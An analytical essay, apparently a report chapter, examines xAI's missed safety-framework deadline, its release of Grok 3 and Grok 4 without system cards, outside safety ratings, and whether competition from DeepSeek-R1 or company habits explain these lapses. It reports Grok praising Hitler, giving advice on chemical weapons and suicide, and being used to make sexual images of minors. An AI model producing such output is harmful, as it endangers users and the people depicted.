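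Because the second version repeated the sentence, the deadline is slightly uncertain. The press used 10 May, but someone who read only the second version would have expected 20 May. The framework that replaced the draft is dated 20 August, 102 days after the first date and 92 days after the second. Either way, xAI took more than twice as long as it had planned.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on The Midas Project's tracking, Gallagher gives a longer delay, putting the August framework six months past the deadline for the Seoul commitments. Gallagher describes the draft as largely placeholders. The six-month figure is right only if the draft did not count as a framework at all, so that xAI was already late when the Paris summit ended. That view is defensible, given how many of the Seoul points the draft missed. But the figure measures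 the delay on a different promise from the one xAI broke in May, and adding the two delays together would count the same months twice.

The Midas Project drew attention to the missed deadline within days of 10 May. Çelebi credits the group with the finding and mentions no response from xAI. The company does not appear to have ever explained the delay, and it mentions neither the draft nor the deadline in the introduction to its August framework. A short notice in May that the work needed until August would have taken almost no effort. It would also have been in the spirit of the Seoul commitments, under which signatories explain publicly when their approach changes and why.

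xAI set its deadline three weeks after DeepSeek released R1 and two weeks after Nvidia's shares fell, so it already knew about the new competitor when it decided that three months would be enough. R1's release was therefore not an unexpected disruption to xAI's timetable, though competition may still have taken up more of its staff's time that spring than it expected.

Because of the delay, the thresholds were still placeholders when xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July. Even if the draft covered Grok 4, nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, could have said whether the model passed.

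## Criticism from outside trackers and the defence of xAI

Critics accused xAI of breaking its public promises about safety and of releasing powerful models without showing that it had tested them. In February 2025, Jimmy Pham, programme manager at the Midas Project, objected to companies profiting from "the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they did not keep. That July, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's launch of Grok 4 without a system card "reckless".

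Most of the systematic criticism comes from organisations that score AI companies on safety or transparency. All of them have given xAI low scores, though the scores are weaker evidence about its conduct than they seem.

### The scores

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, published its first ratings in October 2024. It assessed how six companies red-teamed their models and planned to anticipate threats and reduce risk. xAI came last with 0 out of 5 (Chow, 2024, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, Time). SaferAI called risk management at xAI, Meta and Mistral AI "very weak". Anthropic had the best score, 2.2.

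SaferAI rated the companies again in 2025, after xAI had posted its draft framework, and gave xAI 18%. Google DeepMind got 20%, Meta 22%, OpenAI 33% and Anthropic 35%, and SaferAI rated no company better than "weak".

In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the Midas Project graded the sixteen original signatories on what they had published by the Seoul deadline. Anthropic got the top grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project counted xAI among the ten that fell short, but its announcement did not give xAI's letter grade. It also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so the placeholders in xAI's draft were an extreme case of a common weakness.

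The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best of these sources for following xAI over time. The institute collects evidence on several dozen indicators, and a panel of six to eight experts, most of them academics, grades each company in six areas. The overall score is an average on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) came out in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek-R1. Three more editions followed: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) in July 2025, the institute's next *AI Safety Index* (2025) in December 2025, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026. xAI's results were:

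| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade and score | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Rank | 5th of 6 | 4th of 7 | 4th of 8 | 7th of 9 |
| Best score (Anthropic each time) | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Risk assessment | F | F | D | D- |
| Current harms | D | D+ | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
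| Governance and accountability | F | C- | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | C+ | C | D |

In July 2025 the panel gave xAI 1.5 for safety frameworks, the same score as Google DeepMind and Meta, even though only xAI's framework was a draft. This probably reflects a low opinion of all three, since the reviewers concluded that they could not be highly confident that any of the companies would prevent catastrophic risks.

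xAI's highest marks were for information sharing, which is odd for a company that had published no system card. The institute considers such cards mainly under risk assessment. Information sharing covers other kinds of openness, and in July 2025 xAI got credit for publishing its system prompts, which only Anthropic also did, and for answering the institute's survey.

xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh in 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), while the scores of the top three companies hardly moved. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. xAI had also stopped answering the survey, which it had answered for both editions in 2025. Its score was slightly lower than in December 2024, when the company had published no framework. That comparison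 is rough, because the institute changed some of the indicators and reviewers between editions and added two indicators on incidents and military use in 2026.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, including information about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models. In the 2025 edition, xAI scored 14 out of 100 and tied for last among thirteen companies with Midjourney, which makes image generators. xAI might have gained some points by submitting its own report instead of leaving the Stanford team to prepare one.

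### Documents and conduct

These scores mostly measure what companies publish. Stanford's index measures only this, and The Midas Project's grades depend heavily on the text of each policy. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in July 2025 that its reliance on public information made it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor implementation".

xAI's mark for risk assessment that month is a good example. The panel gave it exactly zero. The institute's evidence sheet listed no evaluations of Grok 3 for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research, but it drew this evidence from model cards, so a company without a card would have had nothing to show however much it had tested. The zero therefore adds little to what the missing card had already revealed.

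The scores also overlap because the institute's July 2025 edition imported SaferAI's analysis of safety frameworks and used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. The low marks that SaferAI and the institute gave xAI's framework therefore partly reflect the same assessment.

The index's grades for current harms come closest to measuring conduct, and they rely partly on outside tests of the models. xAI did poorly there too, scoring 1.5 in July 2025, which was fifth of seven companies and half of OpenAI's 3.0. By 2026 the grade was an F, and reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children on a large scale and to "nudify" people, including minors. It would be hard to blame this grade on missing paperwork or hostile graders. Some of the benchmarks in this part of the index came from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI.

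### xAI's answers about Grok 3

The best evidence in the index about Grok 3 comes from xAI itself. The institute sent its survey to seven companies on 28 May 2025, less than three weeks after xAI missed its framework deadline. Only xAI, OpenAI and Zhipu AI replied. In its answers, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that:

- it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test Grok 3 for dangerous capabilities before release;
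- it had no formal risk-management requirements for using new models widely inside the company;
- it had three full-time staff on a team that did safety research and model improvements such as preventing jailbreaks, and one on product safety;
- it had no written policy requiring it to tell outside authorities if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk.

OpenAI also had no such notification policy, but for its o3 model it named three private testing organisations and the American and British government institutes as outside testers. xAI's figure of four people may slightly understate its safety staffing, because the question was about teams focused mainly on technical safety, and other engineers may have spent part of their time on it. Even so, four is very few for a company that had trained its model on about 200,000 chips.

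xAI also answered that it had released the same version of its model on which it had run its final safety evaluations. If that is right, xAI did evaluate Grok 3 before launch, and did not just test some earlier version. But the question assumed that a company had run such evaluations, and none of the three possible answers allowed it to say that it had run none. The answer is weak evidence that xAI tested Grok 3, and no evidence about how well.

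xAI's draft framework firmly promised that employees could report breaches anonymously, but xAI answered in the survey that its whistleblowing policy did not provide for anonymous reporting. When asked which concerns the policy explicitly covered, it did not select breaches of the safety framework. xAI said it was still implementing the framework, so it may have meant to add these protections later. But this was one of the few firm promises in the draft that outsiders could compare with what xAI did, and xAI had not kept it four months later.

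### The argument over Grok 4

The missing reports led to a public dispute in July 2025, after xAI launched Grok 4. Around the same time, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised. Researchers at two rival companies then criticised xAI on X, as Al-Sibai describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*.

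Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, "but it's not about competition". He called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and complained that the company had published no system card or information about dangerous-capability evaluations, and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and methods of suicide. He wrote that it was "unclear if any safety training was done", and that even DeepSeek-R1, which was easy to jailbreak, "at least sometimes requires jailbreak". He also thought that Grok's new companion mode, in which the chatbot plays a character, would worsen users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

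Marks wrote that xAI had launched Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing" and had broken with the practice of other major developers. He acknowledged that Google and OpenAI also had "issues", since both had recently published cards late, but wrote that, unlike xAI, they "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings".

Hendrycks replied that it was "false" that xAI had done no dangerous-capability evaluations. He gave no results, and xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would be published. Marks said one could only wonder "what evals they ran, whether they were done properly", and whether the results called for more safeguards.

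Barak and Marks both had a commercial interest in making xAI look bad, and relations between Musk and OpenAI were especially poor after his bid for the company in February. This is a good reason to discount how they described xAI's conduct. It matters less for their main factual claim, that xAI had not published a system card, because anyone could check it.

xAI's critics overstated how common good documentation was. According to Al-Sibai, Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that customarily published cards. But the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. xAI fell short of these rivals, but so did Meta, which mentioned such tests without giving quantitative results, and DeepSeek, for which the institute found no tests.

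Hendrycks had an interest too, as xAI's adviser, but he was in a better position to know than its critics. He would have risked his reputation as a safety researcher by inventing tests that xAI's staff knew had never happened. xAI therefore probably ran some dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4. We cannot tell from his statement whether it had done the same for Grok 3 five months earlier, or what it did with any results.

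### Arguments in xAI's defence

xAI has said very little in its own defence. Hendrycks and Igor Babuschkin, the engineer who answered for the February prompt incident, each made one relevant argument. The others below are available to xAI, whether or not anyone there has made them.

No law required xAI to publish a system card for Grok 3. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had yet passed regulation of frontier AI. xAI could add that Musk publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI developers that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. It is consistent to want a rule that binds everyone without following it alone, just as someone can favour higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra.

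The critics accused xAI of breaking its promises and departing from industry custom, not of acting illegally, so this defence does not answer them. The comparison with taxes is also imperfect, because a company that has already run its tests can publish the results with little extra work, and several rivals were doing so. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, told Time that the group's ratings were meant "to fill a hole" until governments made their own assessments. On that view, the absence of a law made voluntary disclosure more important.

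xAI could also point out that its framework was only a draft and its promise to update it voluntary. In its strongest form, this is an argument about incentives. xAI posted an honest first draft on time when some other signatories posted nothing. If critics punish a company for publishing an unfinished policy and a target date, other companies will learn to publish later and promise less.

This defence has some merit, but xAI cannot rely much on the document's draft status, because it also claimed credit for having a framework. The institute's survey let companies answer that they had not yet published an official framework. xAI instead chose "Published & Implementation in progress", about a month after its deadline. The promise was voluntary, but xAI still made it and benefited from appearing beside other responsible developers in Seoul. Pham's complaint was about companies that take this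 benefit without doing what they said.

Hendrycks's reply suggests a further argument, that a company can test a model properly without publishing the results. Publication does not by itself make a model safer, and some results about biological weapons should stay private. Outsiders may also learn little from system cards. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the institute's panel, said of companies' safety work that "it is not yet very effective". In July 2025 another reviewer gave Anthropic the highest mark for risk assessment but still had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time. If an expert had so little confidence even with the best documentation available, the public may have lost little when xAI published none.

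However, that reviewer could judge Anthropic's tests only because Anthropic had described them. She complained that companies rarely explained how each test related to a particular risk, a problem they can fix. Nobody could make a comparable criticism of Grok 3's tests, because xAI had not described them. No independent organisation could vouch for xAI either, since it had commissioned no outside testing. xAI could have named its tests and explained its decision to release the model while withholding anything dangerous. It published a card for Grok 4 that August, so it evidently did not believe such results had to stay secret.

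Even unpublished tests can lead a company to add safeguards or delay a launch, so Al-Sibai goes too far the other way in concluding that it "doesn't matter much" whether xAI tested its model if it released no card.

The best argument for xAI is probably that Grok 3 added little danger, so its weak safeguards did little harm. OpenAI had rated its o1-preview model only a "medium" risk, and Grok 3 was roughly as capable as OpenAI's strongest models, so it may not have been much more dangerous. Stronger safeguards on Grok 3 would not have kept a determined person from getting similar help elsewhere, because anyone could download R1, which had what the Future of Life Institute called an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability".

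This may well be true of February 2025, and no public evidence shows that Grok 3 helped anyone carry out an attack. But xAI would be relying on its rivals' tests while advertising its own model as better than theirs, and similar benchmark scores in mathematics and programming do not guarantee similar abilities in virology. If every developer could excuse weak safeguards by pointing to someone else's, as the argument about R1 does, none would have a reason to improve. Companies also need working safeguards before they build a model that is clearly dangerous. If xAI had test results showing that Grok 3 was low-risk, publishing them would have been the most convincing way to make this argument.

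Finally, xAI could say that releasing Grok openly on X exposes its faults quickly. Babuschkin made a similar argument about the February prompt incident. After Grok 4 launched, users noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. According to Nolan, xAI told the public what had gone wrong, changed the prompts and posted the details online. Millions of users will try things that a safety staff of four would not think of, and xAI seems to have fixed some faults faster than a more secretive company might have.

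Public use usefully supplements testing before release but is a poor substitute for it. Users post screenshots when a chatbot insults people or flatters its owner, but someone who gets real help with a weapon has every reason to keep quiet. The faults that matter most for a safety framework are therefore among the least likely to surface this way. People may also be harmed before the company reacts. By the time reports about sexual images of children reached the panel that graded xAI in 2026, it was too late for a quick correction to help the victims.

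## Two explanations: competition after DeepSeek-R1 or xAI's usual practice

xAI does not appear to have explained either lapse, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from the company's conduct and from what former employees have said. One explanation is competition, which intensified after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Another is that xAI already worked this way and would have done the same without R1. xAI may also have been too new and short-staffed, or it may have been racing OpenAI and paying little attention to DeepSeek.

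### The competition explanation

Many people make the general argument that competition weakens safety commitments. Brittney Gallagher of The Midas Project argues that a company that slows down for safety falls behind competitors that do not, and that the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the commercial stakes. Companies write their own safety rules and judge whether they have followed them, so in a competitive market they tend to loosen the rules even when nobody is negligent.

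Gallagher's most telling evidence is that Anthropic, in February 2026, dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding such a capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024, six months before R1. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for huge training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns.

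Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, that even well-meaning companies have an incentive to "always rush out new products before the competitor does", which he blamed on the lack of regulation. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model, built by three economists, of firms racing to develop advanced AI.

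Applied to Grok 3, the argument would run as follows:

1. Testing a model and reporting the results takes staff and time that a company could use to launch sooner.
2. A company that launches later risks losing users and investors to its rivals.
3. xAI's safety commitments were voluntary, so breaking them cost it little.
4. From 20 January 2025, R1 made delay much more costly for xAI, and the pressure continued through the spring.
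5. Without that pressure, xAI would have published a system card for Grok 3 and updated its framework by May.

The conclusion is that R1 caused both lapses.

Nobody appears to have made this whole argument about xAI. Gallagher cites xAI as one of four companies whose conduct shows that self-regulation is breaking down, but never mentions R1, and lists xAI under "Ignoring the rules" mainly for what it did from August 2025 on. Tegmark was speaking about the industry in general. The first three premises therefore have defenders, but the two about R1's effect on xAI are a reconstruction.

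Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, probably came closest to making the competition argument. In *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, published in his newsletter Interconnects the day after the launch, he predicted that competition from DeepSeek and Grok would make the established developers release their models sooner, and noted that "safety testing" accounted for much of their delay. But he treated xAI as a source of the pressure, alongside DeepSeek, and expected that pressure to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had been far enough ahead to hold finished models back for months. xAI had been behind them and had much less room to wait, with or without R1.

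### The company-practice explanation

Shortly after xAI published its August 2025 framework, Zach Stein-Perlman argued on AI Lab Watch that the company had too few safety staff to do safety research or put more than trivial safeguards in place. Stein-Perlman thought more staff would not have solved the problem, because xAI also seemed to lack "the understanding or will".

Other counts of xAI's safety staff are similar. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that for most of 2025 two or three people worked on the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. *MechaHitler*, an 80,000 Hours video about Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, says xAI had two dedicated safety researchers and had published no safety research by then. xAI's own figure was four. The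 totals probably differ because the sources define safety work differently.

xAI also used loose guardrails as a selling point. When it announced the first Grok in November 2023, it promised "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions" that most other chatbots would reject, according to Briefly's *Under Musk, the Grok disaster was inevitable*. The week after Grok 3 came out, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had an "Unhinged Mode" for deliberately offensive answers, and that Musk said its fewer guardrails made it "maximally truth-seeking". That same month Musk invited users to post their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post", as Lawfare recounts. A company that advertises its chatbot like this has less to gain from a report on how reliably the chatbot refuses requests. Still, xAI could have tested whether Grok helped with weapons and published the results without spoiling the joke.

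Musk's priorities as a manager are the other main part of the case. According to 80,000 Hours, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said Musk set a tone of "a maniacal sense of urgency". Musk uses a five-step method at all his companies, which starts with questioning every requirement and deleting any part of a process that can be removed. The method has advantages, and xAI built its supercomputer in 122 days. But a system card is an easy step to delete, because the product works just as well without one. Katie Harbath, a technology consultant, told The Irish Times that Musk has a reputation for "putting stuff out there, getting fast blowback and then making a change" (*How Elon Musk’s rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale*, 2025).

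Several former employees have described xAI in similar terms. One told The Irish Times in July 2025 that staff were trying to push Grok toward particular views "without sufficient safety testing", probably because Musk gave them too little time. According to Futurism, another called safety a "dead org" at xAI in early 2026, and a third said that safety "means censorship, in a sense" to Musk. Devin Kim, an engineer who had helped train Grok, sued xAI in 2026. He alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 after he repeatedly complained that it was not prioritising safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The American Bazaar reports that his lawsuit mentions the spread of information about weapons of mass destruction.

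The explanation can be stated like this:

1. xAI had very few people who could test a model for severe risks and report the results.
2. It sold Grok partly on its loose guardrails, so it had little commercial reason to report on them.
3. Musk valued speed and disliked procedure, and nobody with enough authority insisted on a system card.
4. All of this was already true before R1 appeared.

The conclusion is that xAI would have launched Grok 3 without a system card, and missed its framework deadline, whatever DeepSeek did.

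The fourth premise needs the most support, because nearly all the testimony is about the period after Grok 3's launch. Some of what former employees objected to was new. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI loosened its rules on sexual material after Musk left his government job in May 2025 and began pressing staff to make Grok more popular. Kim's allegations are also untested, and most of the other former employees are anonymous. The advertising from 2023 is better evidence of what xAI was like before R1, although it doesn't directly show how xAI tested its models.

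### A young company and a race with OpenAI

xAI was just under two years old when it launched Grok 3. OpenAI and Google had spent much longer building up teams to test their models, and such teams are hard to assemble quickly. On this view, xAI's leaders might have been happy to publish a system card but had nobody free to produce one.

This overlaps with the company-practice explanation, since both start from the small number of safety staff. They differ on whether xAI had not had time to hire more or had not tried very hard. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI started a push to recruit safety staff in early 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images that Grok had generated. That suggests the company could have tried earlier, but it does not show how many suitable people would have joined in 2024.

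The other possibility is that xAI was under intense competitive pressure from OpenAI rather than DeepSeek. Musk co-founded OpenAI, later broke with it, and set up xAI in 2023 to compete with developers that had a head start of several years. *Go Grok Yourself* suggested that he may have rushed Grok 3 out to claim first place before OpenAI released its next models. If so, Gallagher would be right about how competition affects safety commitments, but R1 would have had little to do with the missing system card.

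### How the causes combine

xAI's habits may themselves be a product of competition. A company that starts years behind has a reason to work fast, keep procedures to a minimum and advertise whatever its rivals will not offer. By 2025 these could have become habits that no longer depended on any particular competitor. 80,000 Hours blames both Musk's management and the race among developers, and there is nothing inconsistent about that.

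Competitive pressure may also harm safety reporting more at a company whose safety practices are already weak. After a surprise like R1, a developer with a large testing team and a rule that every major model gets a system card might publish the card a few weeks late or drop some of the tests. A company with three safety staff and no such rule might not publish a card at all. If this is what happened at xAI, R1 and the company's usual practice were both necessary, and neither was the only cause.

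A more useful question is whether xAI would have published a system card for Grok 3 if DeepSeek had not released R1 in January 2025 and everything else, including the race with OpenAI, had stayed the same. If it would have, R1 made the difference, even if xAI's weak habits also contributed. If it would not have, competition after R1 does not explain the missing card, however strong competition was in general.

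R1 may have made a system card less likely without deciding the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that xAI had a 20% chance of publishing a card without R1 and a 10% chance with it. R1 would have halved the chance, but xAI would probably not have published a card either way, so its usual practice would be the better explanation.

The missed deadline needs a separate answer, because xAI already knew about R1 when it set the date.

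If developers became less careful about documentation in early 2025, the change in politics could also explain some of it. Donald Trump returned to the presidency on the day DeepSeek released R1, and Interconnects observed that safety was losing its place in public discussion of AI, citing Vice President J.D. Vance's speech at the Paris summit.

### What each explanation predicts

Nobody can rerun early 2025 without R1, but the explanations lead us to expect different things on four questions.

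| Question | Competition after R1 | xAI's usual practice | Young company | Race with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did R1 move Grok 3's schedule? | Yes | No | No | No, OpenAI's plans mattered more |
| Did xAI document earlier models better? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Did rivals under the same pressure behave alike? | Yes | No, they kept publishing cards | Only the young ones | Perhaps, but starting before R1 |
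| Did xAI's conduct change later? | Yes, once the rush had passed | Only under outside pressure | Yes, gradually, as it hired | Not while the race lasted |

If R1 caused the missing card, something at xAI should have changed between R1's release on 20 January and Grok 3's launch on 17 February. xAI might have brought the launch forward, cancelled tests or abandoned a planned card. Outsiders can check launch dates much more easily than cancelled tests. But even an unchanged date would not fully rule out the competition explanation, because without R1 xAI might have postponed the launch to finish a card.

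xAI's earlier models probably offer the best test of the two explanations, since R1 cannot have affected what xAI published in 2023 and 2024. If xAI had reported safety tests for those models and then stopped, we would need to find out what had changed. If it had never reported any, we would not need R1 to explain the missing Grok 3 system card. xAI could reply that its earlier models were weaker and needed less testing. That is a fair point about dangerous capabilities but a poor reason to say nothing about safeguards.

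We would expect the same thing of earlier models under all three alternatives to the competition explanation, and none of them gives us reason to expect that R1 changed the schedule. Evidence on these two questions could therefore count heavily against the competition explanation without showing which alternative is right.

R1 put pressure on every leading developer at about the same time. If most of them stopped publishing system cards, the cause was probably something they had in common, but if most continued, we should look for something particular to xAI. However, xAI's rivals had more staff and might have coped with pressure that xAI could not, so R1 could still have affected xAI even if the others kept publishing.

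**Later conduct** is the hardest evidence to interpret because competition did not end in the spring of 2025. If every later lapse is attributed to continuing pressure, no later conduct could count against the competition explanation. That explanation can be tested if it treats R1 as a temporary shock. We would then expect xAI to have published a late system card for Grok 3 once the rush was over and to have documented its next major model on time. The most useful evidence is from before California's SB 53 applied to xAI, because under every explanation we would expect more disclosure once the law required it.

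## xAI's releases and schedules before DeepSeek-R1

Musk had promised Grok 3 for the end of 2024, so it was already late when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. By then xAI had released several models, apparently without publishing the results of any safety tests, so R1 could not have caused it to stop publishing them. R1 could still have affected how xAI finished and launched Grok 3.

### Grok 3's promised and actual dates

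On 1 July 2024 Musk wrote on X that Grok 3 would come at the "end of year" after training on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, as Neowin's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 due in August* (2024) reported. Three weeks later he announced that xAI's new computing cluster had started training and would produce the "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December". The Decoder, in *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024), took him to mean Grok 3. The dates compare with R1's release as follows:

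| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Musk announces Grok 2, planned for May |
| 1 July 2024 | Musk promises Grok 2 for August and Grok 3 for the end of the year |
| 22 July 2024 | xAI's new cluster has begun training, according to Musk |
| 13 August 2024 | xAI releases Grok 2 |
| 31 December 2024 | The year ends without Grok 3 |
| Early or mid-January 2025 | xAI finishes pretraining Grok 3 |
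| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 13 February 2025 | Musk says Grok 3 is weeks away |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI launches Grok 3, which is still in training |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Two accounts of the launch differ slightly on when xAI finished pretraining Grok 3. Junge puts it in early January in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, a set of personal notes. *Musk's xAI unveils new AI chatbot Grok 3* (2025), a press report, puts it about a month before the launch, or mid-January. Neither source is strong, but even if xAI finished a few days after R1 came out, it had been running the cluster for about six months, and nothing DeepSeek did in late January could have changed what xAI had already built.

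Interconnects dates the change in the industry from DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together. V3 came out in late December 2024, almost six months after Musk had promised Grok 3. Grok 3 was due that same week, so V3 came too late to bring its release forward.

R1 could have influenced the last four weeks before the launch, which xAI spent adding reasoning to the base model. Because of R1, the company may have prioritized this work or shown it to the public before it was ready. But xAI had other reasons to want a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 was months old by then, and SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3-mini and a Google model as competitors alongside R1. Even without R1, xAI would have looked behind if it had launched Grok 3 with no reasoning mode.

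R1 could also have influenced the launch date. On 13 February Musk told the Dubai conference that the world would see Grok 3 in a matter of weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI’s ‘Scary Smart’ Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025). xAI launched it four days later. Musk may have been speaking loosely, or xAI may have decided at the last moment to launch early. R1 is not the obvious reason for such a late decision, because it had been out for more than three weeks when Musk spoke.

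Launching an unfinished model was also normal for xAI. It had called Grok 1 "a very early beta product" and Grok 2 an "early preview", and it described Grok 3 as both a beta and an early preview. The time between pretraining and launch was not unusually short either. xAI finished pretraining Grok 1 in October 2023 and announced it on 3 November, at most five weeks later. For Grok 3, the gap was four to seven weeks. The comparison is imperfect because xAI first offered Grok 1 to a limited number of American users, while it offered Grok 3 to paying subscribers immediately. Still, there is no sign in these schedules that R1 made xAI compress its usual process.

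xAI does not appear to have ever said that R1 changed its plans. In its Grok 3 announcement, xAI mentioned DeepSeek only in a benchmark table. The accounts of the livestream by Axios, SiliconANGLE and heise online, in *xAI releases Grok 3*, contain no such remark either, although Musk did claim that Grok 3 outperformed models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. According to heise online, the team opened by stressing how quickly it had developed its models, given that it started in 2023 and other companies before 2019. That boast makes sense against OpenAI or Google but not against DeepSeek, which was as young as xAI.

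The lack of a statement is weak evidence, since a company that had cut its testing short because of a rival would be unlikely to announce it. DeepSeek may have influenced one feature of Grok 3. xAI hid part of the model's reasoning to prevent distillation, the use of a large model's output to train a smaller one, and heise online noted that DeepSeek had been accused of doing this illegally. Even if xAI had DeepSeek in mind, protecting its work from copying has no obvious connection with whether it reported safety tests.

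### What xAI published about its earlier models

xAI did publish something called a model card for its first model, Grok 1, in November 2023. xAI's *Model card* is about 200 words long and has five entries: model details, intended uses, limitations, training data and evaluation. Under limitations, xAI warned that the model could "hallucinate" (state false things as fact) and that people should check its work. Under evaluation, it wrote that early testers had tried out a version of the model, "including adversarial testing".

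That phrase is the card's only mention of safety testing. xAI did not say how many testers there were, what they tried, or what they found. The card also has no dangerous-capability evaluations and does not describe any safeguards. If xAI's statement is accurate, though, the company did some red-teaming before it released its first model.

xAI took much more care over measuring what Grok 1 could do. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company warned that its benchmark scores might be inflated because the questions were on the web and could have slipped into the training data. To check, staff gave the model a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics that came out after they had collected that data, and graded the answers by hand. Grok 1 got 59%, a C, and GPT-4 got 68%. A company that could do this could also have written down how Grok 1 responded to a few hundred dangerous requests.

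xAI introduced the Grok 1 card as "a summary of the important technical details". The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published 21 months later, was xAI's first model card in the sense of a system card. It starts from the company's Risk Management Framework, divides severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, and covers both tests of the model's behaviour and safeguards. AI Lab Watch wrote in 2025 that xAI had published its "first model card" that August, which is correct only if the term means a system card, because xAI had already used the name for the Grok 1 document.

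xAI produced a minimal card in 2023, so it must have known that developers customarily published such documents. It apparently produced none for the models that followed.

On 17 March 2024, xAI next released Grok 1 itself in downloadable form. xAI's short note, *Open Release of Grok-1*, states that the company was releasing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* that xAI had "quietly released" the model and that, with 314 billion parameters, it was the largest language model ever made publicly available.

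The downloadable version was the base model from the end of pretraining, before xAI had trained it to hold a conversation, so it would not have learned to refuse anything. xAI could not have withdrawn the model if someone had found a serious problem, which is a reason to test it especially carefully before release, but the note contains no safety information. In xAI's favour, Grok 1 was weaker than the best models of the time, and anyone with enough hardware could examine it directly, a form of openness that OpenAI did not offer with GPT-4.

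About two weeks later xAI announced Grok 1.5. The announcement, *Grok-1.5*, reports that the model's score on a competition mathematics test more than doubled, from 23.9% to 50.6%, and that it could now handle 128,000 tokens of text at once. The rest of the announcement is about training infrastructure, and none of it concerns safety. In April xAI followed with a version that could also process images, which xAI's *Grok-1.5V* describes as competitive with "existing frontier multimodal models" in several areas.

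Grok 2 is the most important of these models to compare with Grok 3, because xAI released it exactly twelve weeks after agreeing to the Seoul commitments. *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024) gives benchmark scores and a Chatbot Arena ranking above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. It also describes how xAI's human raters compared pairs of answers, concentrating on whether the model followed instructions and got its facts right. xAI may also have had them check for harmful answers, but the announcement does not mention this. The only protective measures it describes are for business customers' accounts, such as multi-factor authentication. It reports no safety tests, lists no limitations and does not link to a model card.

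xAI added an image generator to Grok at the same time. It used a model called Flux from Black Forest Labs, a German company that had launched only on 1 August, twelve days earlier. In the announcement, xAI wrote that it was "experimenting" with Flux to expand what Grok could do on X. Subscribers were soon making pictures of Kamala Harris as a dominatrix and Donald Trump as Rambo, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X’s chatbot*. Alejandra Caraballo, a civil rights lawyer at Harvard, called the generator "reckless" and "irresponsible", less than three months before the American presidential election.

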